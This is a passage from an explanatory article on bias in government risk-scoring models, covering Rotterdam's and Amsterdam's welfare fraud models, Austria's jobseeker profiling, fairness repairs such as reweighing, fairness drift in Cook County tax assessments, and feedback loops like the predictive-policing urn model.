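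The greater danger is that different groups came into the data in different ways. An excess of fraud cases that was the same for everyone would have raised all the scores without changing the ranking much. But suppose 60% of cases from tips and 30% of cases from campaigns are labeled as fraud, for women and men alike. If 70% of the women in the data came from tips but only 30% of the men did, then 51% of the women and 39% of the men would be labeled as fraud cases. A model trained on this data would learn to score women as riskier, even if women and men in the city commit fraud equally often.

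The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age nevertheless influenced the scores more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

The labels may also have lumped honest oversights together with fraud, since welfare recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation.

### What reporters found by running the Rotterdam model

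The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' opinions, but not race, ethnicity or place of birth. One caseworker wrote that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application", according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. In the second, they made copies of the data and set one characteristic to the same value for everyone in each copy, for example making everyone a woman in one and a man in the other. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from that characteristic.

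Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data as a whole. But when the reporters changed the data so that everybody had one child, and changed nothing else, the share of people with high scores was only 1.09 times its usual level. Much of the difference for parents therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

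By contrast, changing only the sex of everyone in the data widened the gap between women and men. Women's average score was originally 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap rose to almost 0.02 because other differences between women and men had hidden part of the effect. In the second experiment, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the high-risk threshold.

About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the reporters set everyone's data to show poor Dutch, 2.22 times as many people scored above the threshold as when they set it to show good Dutch. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

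The effects also added up. When everyone in the data was changed into a migrant mother, more than five times as many people scored above the threshold as when everyone was changed into a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people may have had characteristics that rarely occur together in real life.

The reporters did not receive the labels, so they couldn't calculate error rates or tell whether some groups committed more fraud. But the model's weak performance makes the disparities hard to defend. Internal documents described it as 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to precision, about 32% of its flags were correct, so about two-thirds of the people it selected had done nothing wrong.

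Rotterdam's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the test. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal checks found bias it couldn't remove.

### Sex as an input in Austria

Austria's employment service planned to use a score called AMAS to decide how much support to offer jobseekers. The three groups that Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe had these limits:

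- Group A had more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months. The service planned to give them less support.
- Group C had less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years. The service would send them to outside providers.
- Group B was everyone else, and would get most of the service's training and other support.

In the main model, published in 2018, being a woman or a citizen of a non-EU country lowered a person's score. Caring responsibilities also lowered it, but only for women. Critics said the model reproduced past discrimination in the labour market. But a lower score could also help a woman by moving her from group A to group B, where she would get more support. If it moved her from B to C, she would lose the service's own support.

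In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) tested a separate version for young adults, which used only groups A and B. They rebuilt it from published figures and applied it to records of 678 people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014. This version raised women's scores, but having a child lowered them by more.

The model put about a third of the people in the wrong group. Most of them had been put in group B but found work anyway. About a third of the young people found enough work to count as re-employed, so a rule that put everyone in group B would have been right about as often as the model.

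As with any score used to allocate help, the more harmful error was leaving out people who needed support, in this case people placed in group A who then didn't find work. They made up half of group A, although the system's documentation had reported 27%. The published gaps imply that the model placed about 21% of women and about 2% of men in group A. Among people who didn't find work, the share wrongly placed in group A was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Women in the test data found work more often than men, but only by nine percentage points, so the model exaggerated the difference.

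These results come from a test set of about 200 people, only about 20 of them in group A. The researchers found similar accuracy on the full data, but the size of the gender gap remains uncertain. The target is also flawed, since caseworkers were already helping some of these people. Someone who found work because of a training course would count as someone who didn't need support.

No one will be able to test the system in use. The service had planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021, according to Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. Eurofound (2025) reports that another court ruled in September 2025 that the system did not breach EU data protection law, and confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions. By then the service had deleted the data and the project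 had ended, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A model can reproduce a bias against a group without data on who belongs to it, so removing sex from the Austrian model's inputs might not remove its bias. The health score didn't use race, and the child-welfare score didn't use indigenous status. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

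A city has 1,000 migrant applicants and 1,000 others. Both groups make mistakes in 10% of their applications, but suspicious caseworkers have recorded mistakes for 30% of the migrants. The city deletes migrant status and trains a model with the applicant's district as its only input:

| | Migrants | Others | Recorded mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 800 | 200 | 26% |
| **South** | 200 | 800 | 14% |

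If the threshold is 25%, the model flags everyone in the north, which is 80% of the migrants and 20% of the others. Migrants are therefore still four times as likely to be flagged. With migrant status as an input, the model would have flagged all the migrants and nobody else, so deleting it narrowed the gap, but most of the unfairness remained. If the city adds more inputs related to migration, such as language courses or the type of identity document, the results will move back towards those of the original model.

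Deleting an attribute such as sex can make a model less fair. Suppose a break in employment usually means illness for men and parental leave for women. A model without data on jobseekers' sex treats all breaks alike, so it may underestimate how likely women returning from leave are to find work.

Deleting every input related to a protected attribute such as ethnicity would remove almost all useful data. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a person's past offences, which may partly reflect how police treated that person's ethnic group. They propose *counterfactual fairness*, under which a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

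Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding test than the one the Rotterdam reporters ran. They changed one input and kept the rest the same, so any model that doesn't use sex would pass their test for sex. Counterfactual fairness also requires the auditor to consider how the person's education, work and dealings with officials would have differed if their sex had been different. This takes a causal model of how these things affect each other. Different causal models can fit the same data, so the result depends partly on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

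An agency can leave a protected attribute out of its model and still record it for audits. The child-welfare auditors recommended doing this for indigenous and migrant status.

### Repairs before, during and after training

*Before training*, engineers can change the data. One common method, *reweighing*, gives each past case a weight:

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

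In the Austrian training data, 40.3% of the people were women and 34.0% of all people found work. If the two were unrelated, 13.7% of the people would have been women who found work, but the actual figure was 16.2%. Each of these women therefore gets a weight of 13.7 / 16.2, or 0.85, while each man who found work gets 1.15. In the weighted data, women and men find work equally often. (Amsterdam also reweighted the training data for its welfare model.)

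*During training*, engineers can add a fairness condition to the search for the best weights on the inputs. For logistic regression, one version is:

minimise the prediction error, subject to |covariance of sex and *s*| ≤ *c*

Here *s* is the person's sum before the computer turns it into a score, and *c* is a small number chosen by the engineers. Roughly, the condition keeps women's average sum close to men's.

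After training, engineers can change how scores become decisions without changing the model, for example by setting different thresholds for men and women. This works even if the agency can't retrain the model. But it requires the agency to treat two people with the same score differently because of their sex, which the law sometimes forbids.

Achterhold and colleagues tried all three approaches. They applied some of them to the employment service's model and others to a new logistic regression trained on the young Viennese. The last two columns show the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points:

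| Model | Accuracy | Precision in group A | Gap in being put in group A | Gap in being wrongly put there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Service's model** | 67% | 50% | 19 | 19 |
| **Service's model, repaired after training** | 64% | 38% | 2 | 4 |
| **New model** | 69% | 55% | 30 | 23 |
| **New model, reweighed before training** | 66% | 48% | 10 | 9 |
| **New model, repaired during training** | 66% | 49% | 12 | 0 |
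| **New model, repaired after training** | 65% | 45% | 3 | 3 |

The researchers consider the three-point loss of accuracy tolerable, but the correction to the service's model looks worse for jobseekers than that loss implies. Among all those who didn't find work, the share wrongly put in group A rose from 7% to 11%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this share fell from about 19% to 13% for women but rose from almost zero to about 10% for men, so much of the new equality came from wrongly denying support to more men.

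These repairs also depend on the labels. If caseworkers wrongly recorded some migrants' applications as incorrect, a repair that equalises error rates will equalise errors measured against those wrong labels. Reweighing doesn't have quite this problem because it removes the link between group and label, but it removes the link even when it is real. None of the three repairs can detect that engineers chose the wrong target. The health researchers reduced the bias by changing what the model predicted, without any special fairness method.

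### Four repairs on Bristol's data

A bias correction that works on past data may not work on future cases. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing on Bias Mitigation* by training their own models, rather than auditing a system in use, to predict crime rates in the 34 wards of Bristol, England. The models used public data on jobs, schoolchildren and residents' race and religion.

They considered a model unfair if its predictions were less accurate for some wards than for others. For each racial or religious group, they divided the wards into those with a high and a low share of residents from that group, and compared the average errors. They then tried four repairs, all of which change the training data or the weight given to it:

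- *Oversampling* duplicates cases from the smaller set of wards.
- *MixUp* creates artificial cases by averaging pairs of real ones.
- *Perturbation* adds small random changes to the duplicated cases.
- *Reweighting* gives more weight to cases from the smaller set.

The researchers tested four repairs on four kinds of model and four racial or religious groups, for a total of 64 combinations. They counted a repair as effective if it reduced the gap in errors by more than 25%. When they trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022, three combinations were effective. When they split the data from all the years at random into training and test sets, six were effective.

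The difference between three and six out of 64 could easily be due to chance. The repairs' low success rate in both tests is more striking. Some repairs made things much worse. In the test on 2022 data, perturbation increased one model's gap between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

That gap may have more to do with the city centre than with Chinese residents. They make up less than 1% of the population in most wards but 7.6% in the Central ward. The researchers set the dividing line halfway between the lowest and highest shares, so the "high" set may contain few, if any, wards other than Central. If crime is unusually common there, large errors would be likely whoever lived there. A benefits agency that scores individuals would have many more people to compare, so its repairs might work better.

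The researchers also removed race and religion from the inputs, which narrowed some gaps but left the largest almost unchanged. With one model, the gap for white residents fell from 2.5 to 0.6, while the gap for Chinese residents went from 13.4 to 13.5.

Bo and colleagues blame the failures partly on changes in the data. More than half of the inputs shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. Crime fell during the Covid lockdowns, and the share of children eligible for free school meals began to rise after the government changed the rules in 2018. The data on race and religion came from the 2021 census, which is held every ten years. A repair that balanced the groups correctly in 2021 could therefore become less accurate as people moved.

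## Unfairness that appears when a system goes live

The Bristol researchers never used their models on anyone, but Amsterdam tried a similar repair on a model that went on to score real welfare applicants. The original version had wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often. The repair worked in testing, but in a live pilot in 2023 the repaired model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

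### What the city wanted from Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the investigations department if something looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

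In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing debt, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

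The city also consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients. The council got the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made the algorithm "disproportionate".

### Fifteen inputs and a threshold of 0.56

The final model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier welfare applications and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality, age and possible proxies for them, such as postcodes.

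The model was an *explainable boosting machine*. Like the logistic regression that scored Ana, it adds up a contribution from each input, but it learns a curve for each input instead of a single weight. It could learn, for example, that a second address adds nothing to the score and a fifth adds a lot. Staff can plot each curve and see why an applicant got a high score.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and had it flag every application that scored above 0.56. This threshold was less strict than it sounds, because the share of training cases that warranted investigation was far higher than the share of applications caseworkers normally flagged. If the true rates were 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and the two populations were otherwise alike, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. To flag only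 people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

### Choosing a measure and reweighting the data

The city chose to equalize the false positive share across groups to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. According to Lighthouse Reports, it rejected the false discovery rate because it saw this as a measure of the model's efficiency that reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

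Even if a model wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in two groups, people who applied correctly can face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in the other. In the city's test data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants warranted no investigation. If the model wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in each group, it flags about 19% of the Dutch applicants who warranted no investigation and 25% of the non-Dutch ones.

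The city tested the first version on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

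The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. The reweighing formula from the Austrian example gives these weights for 1,000 invented cases:

| | Investigation worthy | Not investigation worthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Western nationality** | 300 cases, weight 1.12 | 300 cases, weight 0.88 |
| **Non-Western nationality** | 260 cases, weight 0.86 | 140 cases, weight 1.26 |

Weighting raises the share of investigation-worthy cases from 50% to 56% among Western cases and lowers it from 65% to 56% among non-Western cases. The city's weights shifted the shares in the same directions.

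The weights can change a model even if it does not use nationality as an input. Suppose non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file. Without the weights, the model learns to give higher scores to people with several addresses, partly because officials labelled more non-Western cases as worth investigating. The weights remove that reason, so the number of addresses affects the score less. If people with several addresses also make more mistakes within each nationality, the model can still learn that.

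On the test applications, the new version wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city hadn't tried to correct any other disparity, and the disparity for men remained. The gap grew for full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against a combined group such as migrant women.

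### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the model on all incoming applications, though the *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee decided whether the case needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

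The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed since the first test in most of its comparisons. The number of investigations went up instead of down, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

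### The caseworkers were biased too

While developing the model, the city had also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do before launching one. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers flag applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision".

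Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

### What could have reversed the disparities

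*The applicants changed.* More than a year passed between the end of the test period and the pilot, and part of the test period fell during Covid restrictions. But an explanation based on changed applicants has to say what changed about them. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where only the base rates change. People who made mistakes still look like earlier people who made mistakes, and the same goes for people who didn't. The false positive and false negative rates then stay the same in every group, but the selection rate moves:

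selection rate = base rate × share of true cases found + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a model flags 60% of a group's applications that contain mistakes and 10% of those that are correct. If 20% of the group's applications contain mistakes (the base rate), the model flags 20% of them all, and 60% of the flags are right. If the base rate rises to 30%, it flags 25%, and 72% of the flags are right. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with equal selection rates across groups will lose that equality when the base rates change, unless the changes offset each other exactly.

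The false positive share also changes with the base rate, because it equals the false positive rate times the share of the group without a mistake. This makes a change in base rates an unlikely explanation for the gap in Amsterdam's pilot. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares at the base rates in the test data, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Had both base rates then dropped to the same low level, the model would have wrongly flagged a share of non-Dutch applicants about 30% larger than that of Dutch applicants. In the pilot, however, the share was larger for Dutch applicants. With a Dutch base rate of 7%, the non-Dutch rate would have to be above 29% to produce that result. So if a change in the applicants caused the gap, their inputs to the model probably changed too. For example, more Dutch applicants with correct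 applications might have had several addresses.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. This would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed it by raising the threshold. It explains the reversal less well, since a low threshold leads to more wrong flags in every group. It could still affect the gap if, say, many women in the pilot had scores just above 0.56.

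The reweighting may have gone too far. If the city tried several sets of weights and kept the one that closed the gap on the test applications, that result may have been partly luck and might not have held for new applicants. But the disparity between men and women also reversed, even though the city didn't reweight by sex. Reweighting by nationality could have affected women indirectly, as it did parents. However, it didn't remove the disadvantage for men on the test applications, so something else must have differed in the pilot.

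*Investigators judged the cases differently.* A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides it is, and those decisions were partly subjective. In the test, experts reinvestigated old cases without consequences for anyone, while staff in the pilot were deciding about people who were waiting for money. The pilot's disparities ran in the same direction as those in the caseworkers' process, where flags also led to real investigations. Perhaps investigators handling live cases were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, which would make flags on those groups look wrong more often, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. This is a guess, but the city could test it by checking selection rates, which don't depend on investigators' verdicts. If the model flagged women and Dutch applicants relatively more often than before, labelling can't fully explain the disparities.

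### Could it have been chance?

The articles give the 22% difference without the numbers of women and men behind it, but the total of nearly 1,600 applications is enough for a rough check. Suppose half the applicants were women. The uncertainty then depends on how common wrong flags were:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.81 to 1.83 |
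| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |

In the first two rows, the interval includes 1, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The difference becomes statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants, which is possible given how many people it flagged. An uneven split between women and men would widen the intervals.

The change since the test was larger than 22%, because the model had previously wrongly flagged men more often. But the earlier figure has sampling error too. If both tests had 1,600 applicants and wrongly flagged about 10% of them, chance could still explain the whole change. Several disparities reversed together, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real change, though the groups overlap. For instance, nearly everyone with a Dutch nationality also counts as having a Western one, so those two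 reversals are partly the same result.

Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest disparity that a sample can reveal. If the model wrongly flagged about 10% of men, a pilot of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of about 1.45. To have the same chance of detecting a ratio of 1.22, the city would have needed about 6,400 applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At 1,600 applications every three months, a year would have produced about 6,400.

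The pilot therefore doesn't establish that the model was biased against women, and nobody has established why the disparities reversed. The city still had good reason to stop, because De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and the model wasn't finding more of the cases it was built to find. Continuing for a year would have put thousands more people through an unproven check.

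### Tests that tell the causes apart

An agency in Amsterdam's position could learn a lot by rerunning frozen copies of its models on old and new applications. The city had two versions of the model and two sets of applications, which makes four combinations:

| | Applications from 2021–22 | Applications from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **First version** | More wrong flags for men and non-Dutch applicants | Not reported |
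| **Reweighted version** | Nationality gap nearly gone, men still worse off | More wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants |

Testing the first version on the pilot data would help show why the reweighted version wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants. If the first version also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the reweighting can't have been the main cause, and either the applicants or the investigators' judgements must have changed. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the weights probably overcorrected for the new applicants. The city would have to investigate some extra people to find out, because the first version would flag applicants whom nobody checked during the pilot.

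An agency can also *reweight the old cases to match the new population*. This has a different purpose from the reweighting that Amsterdam did before training, because here the model stays the same and the weights only change how much each old case counts in the test. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of applicants with several addresses and 5% of everyone else, regardless of sex. In the old data, 40% of both women and men have several addresses, so the model wrongly flags 11% of each. Among new applicants, the share with several addresses is still 40% for men but has risen to 60% for women. The auditor gives each old case a weight:

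weight = share of the group's new applications with these inputs / share of its old applications with these inputs

Old cases of women with several addresses get a weight of 60 / 40, or 1.5, and those of other women get 40 / 60, or 0.67. In the weighted data, the model wrongly flags 14% of women and 11% of men. If the live system shows the same gap, the change in applicants is enough to explain it. If it wrongly flags 17% of women, the change leaves three percentage points unexplained. The method can't account for applicants unlike anyone in the old data, and it assumes that a flag on someone with given inputs is as likely to be wrong as before.

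To find out whether the labels changed, the agency can have a sample of files relabelled blind. It mixes old and new files, both flagged and unflagged, and removes dates, scores, names and earlier decisions. Two investigators judge each file separately. If they often disagree, the labels are too unreliable to support conclusions about small disparities. If the reversal disappears under the new labels, a change in the investigators' standards probably caused it. The blinding won't be perfect, because the bank statements will still contain some clues to a person's sex or background.

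Lastly, the agency can keep its previous process running alongside the model. If caseworkers and the model screen the same new applications and both start wrongly flagging more women, the cause probably lies outside the model. Accounts of the Amsterdam pilot differ on whether this comparison was possible. Pulitzer Center writes that a human also reviewed each application, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a comparison but halved the sample for testing the model.

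### Where the distinction blurs

These tests don't always give a clear answer, because unfairness in use often depends on a weakness that was already in the model. In the address example, the model learned in training to treat several addresses as a warning sign. This created no disparity between women and men until more women with several addresses applied. The disparity is emergent by the definition used here, since nobody could have found it among people like those in the training data. But it still depended on what the model learned in training, and retraining with better data might have prevented the harm.

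The mismatch between Amsterdam's training data and its applicants is a similar case. Any harm from it appears in use, but the city could have checked for the mismatch before the pilot. To excuse a disparity, an agency therefore has to show both that it was emergent and that the agency couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

### Fairness drift

A model's disparities can also keep changing for years after launch, which researchers call *fairness drift*. Liu's *Fairness Drift* (2026) credits the term to *Emerging algorithmic bias* by Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025). But an earlier paper on clinical software, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had already defined it as performance drifting differently across groups.

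Liu studied property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county taxes homes on their assessed value, and it had long assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. A new assessor replaced the old method, a mix of simple regressions and manual adjustments, with a machine learning model. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. This rollout is close to an experiment because one office introduced the same system three times under different conditions.

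In Chicago, the change removed about half of the disparity. Before it, a home worth twice as much as another typically had an assessed value that was about 26% lower as a share of its price. Afterwards, the difference was about 14%. By Liu's preferred method, the effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis and narrowly misses significance in another. In the north, the disparity hardly changed, but assessments there had already been much more accurate.

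The southern suburbs had started out as unequal as Chicago, but the new system brought no detectable improvement. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessed values stayed fixed between reassessments, so they fell most relative to prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and the disparity shrank by nearly a fifth before any homes were reassessed. In 2023, price growth stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest. The model was trained on prices from the boom, so its valuations there were too high. Prices in similar Chicago neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model's valuations were too low.

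An audit of Chicago alone would have found the system fair, while an audit covering only the southern suburbs would have found no benefit. Liu concludes that agencies should conduct audits when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. By contrast, New York City requires an annual bias audit for hiring algorithms, and the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial change to the system itself.

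The comparison with benefits is limited because an assessed value stays in force for up to three years while prices change, whereas a benefits model scores each new applicant afresh. But the model also stays fixed until someone retrains it, and rents, jobs and family circumstances can change faster for some groups than for others.

There is less direct evidence on models that score people. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that, across test years, the gap between racial groups varied from about one to three percentage points in selection rates and from one to eight in the share of true cases found. The largest changes coincided with a simulated recession, so these results show that drift can happen but are weak evidence of how common it is.

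An agency can watch for drift with a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time and signals when the total passes a set limit. *KAISEN* (2026) applies it to gaps in error rates between groups in clinical models, and describes the work as an initial probe. Suppose a city compares the false positive rates for women and men each month. It subtracts an allowance of one percentage point from the gap, adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes five. If the rate for women is higher by two, three, one and four points in successive months, the total goes to one, three, three and six, and the city raises the alarm in the fourth month.

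At the pilot's pace of about 530 applications a month, with about 10% of applicants wrongly flagged, this rule would take four or five months on average to detect a lasting gap of 2.2 points. It would also raise a false alarm by chance about once every two years. A higher alarm level would produce fewer false alarms, but more women would go through needless investigations before the city noticed a real gap.

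## Feedback between scores and the data they produce

House prices in Cook County changed for reasons outside the assessor's model, but a model can also change its own training data. An agency uses scores to decide whom to check, the checks produce the labels, and engineers train the next model on those labels. If the agency has checked one group more than others, it may therefore check that group even more in future.

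### Two districts with the same error rate

A hypothetical city receives 1,000 benefit applications a year from each of its two districts, East and West, and 10% of the applications from each district are incorrect. The city can afford 400 checks a year. In the first year, East happens to have more caseworkers, so it gets 220 checks and West gets 180. Every year after that, managers move 40 checks to the district where staff found more errors the year before.

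| Year | Checks in East | Checks in West | Errors found in East | Errors found in West | East's share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 220 | 180 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| **2** | 260 | 140 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| **3** | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| **4** | 340 | 60 | 34 | 6 | 85% |

By the fourth year, East has almost six times as many recorded errors as West. In the sixth year, West gets no checks. This happens without any prejudice or wrong decisions by caseworkers.

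The managers' rule makes the imbalance grow. If the managers divided the checks in proportion to the errors found, East would keep getting about 55% of the checks, and the imbalance would persist without growing.

The city could avoid the loop by training the model only on checked applications. Staff found errors in 10% of their checks in both districts every year, and the model could learn that rate. The loop starts if the city counts errors without dividing by the number of checks, or if it labels every unchecked application as correct. With those assumed labels, the recorded error rate in year four is 3.4% for East and 0.6% for West.

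Leaving out the unchecked cases isn't always enough. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer whose model used two characteristics of each claim. Both had a true weight of 1, but the insurer started with estimates of 2 and 1. When it always investigated the claim with the highest score, it saw only claims with both characteristics at their maximum. From these it could learn the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately, and its estimates were still wrong after 1,000 investigations. When it picked claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be picked, the estimates settled on the true weights. If a benefits model put too much weight on a characteristic that is common among migrants, checking only the top scorers might never correct it.

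### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known mathematical model of the loop, in which one police officer covers two districts. An urn represents the crime records, with a red ball for each crime recorded in one district and a black ball for each crime recorded in the other. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

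The basic version makes these assumptions:

- The records contain the number of crimes but not the number of patrols.
- The officer discovers crime at each district's true rate.
- Only patrols produce records.

If the two crime rates are equal, the correct share of red balls is 50%, but later patrols don't return it to that level. The share settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With 22 red and 18 black balls, matching the city's first-year records, the red share would end up between about 40% and 70% in 95% of runs.

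If the rates differ at all, the officer eventually patrols only the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. When a new ball goes into the urn, the chance that it is red is

(red balls × red rate) / (red balls × red rate + black balls × black rate)

If red stands for the 11% district and the urn is evenly split, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being red. As the share of red balls rises, that district gets more patrols, which further raises the chance that the next ball added is red.

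This can take an extremely long time, however. Starting from 20 balls of each colour and ignoring chance, the 11% district would need about 1,700 recorded crimes to reach a 60% share and about 600 billion to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 20%, the higher-rate district would need only about 1,600 to reach 90%. The loop also speeds up if old records drop out of the data. In the researchers' simulation of two Oakland districts, where old records did drop out, all patrols ended up in a district that should have received 57% of them.

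Records from outside the feedback loop make a large difference. If residents report crimes at the true rate and their reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives the 11% district 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. Employers' absence records, like those the Swedish agency now receives, could correct a benefits agency's data in the same way if they arrive whether or not the agency suspects someone.

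But outside records can also have gaps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police.

Ensign and colleagues break the loop by discarding some of the crimes the officer discovers. After each discovery, they draw a second ball from the urn and keep the record only if the two balls differ in colour. A district that gets 90% of the patrols therefore loses 90% of its discovered crimes, while the other loses 10%. The mix of colours in the urn then converges to the true ratio between the districts' crime rates.

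### Loops in records, behaviour and circumstances

In the urn model, the scores affect only what the police record. In real life they can also affect what people do and how they live. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five types of loop by the part of the system that a decision changes. For public services, it is simpler to ask what changes in the world:

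- *Records*: the agency observes some people more closely than others, as in East and West.
- *Behaviour*: people stop claiming, or change what they declare, because of how the agency treats them.
- *Circumstances*: a decision changes someone's life, for example when a wrongful investigation leaves them in debt.

When people stop claiming benefits, they disappear from the data. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform where users left if they got no relevant recommendation, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who stayed. One group shrank from about half of the 1,000 users to 89. A benefits office works differently, but a group that gives up on claiming could become too small in the data for the agency to notice how badly the model works for its members.

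Checks can also make people more careful, which is often their purpose. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) models audits that deter false declarations and weighs the savings against their cost. If the checks work, old records will overstate the current error rate of the people the agency checked most.

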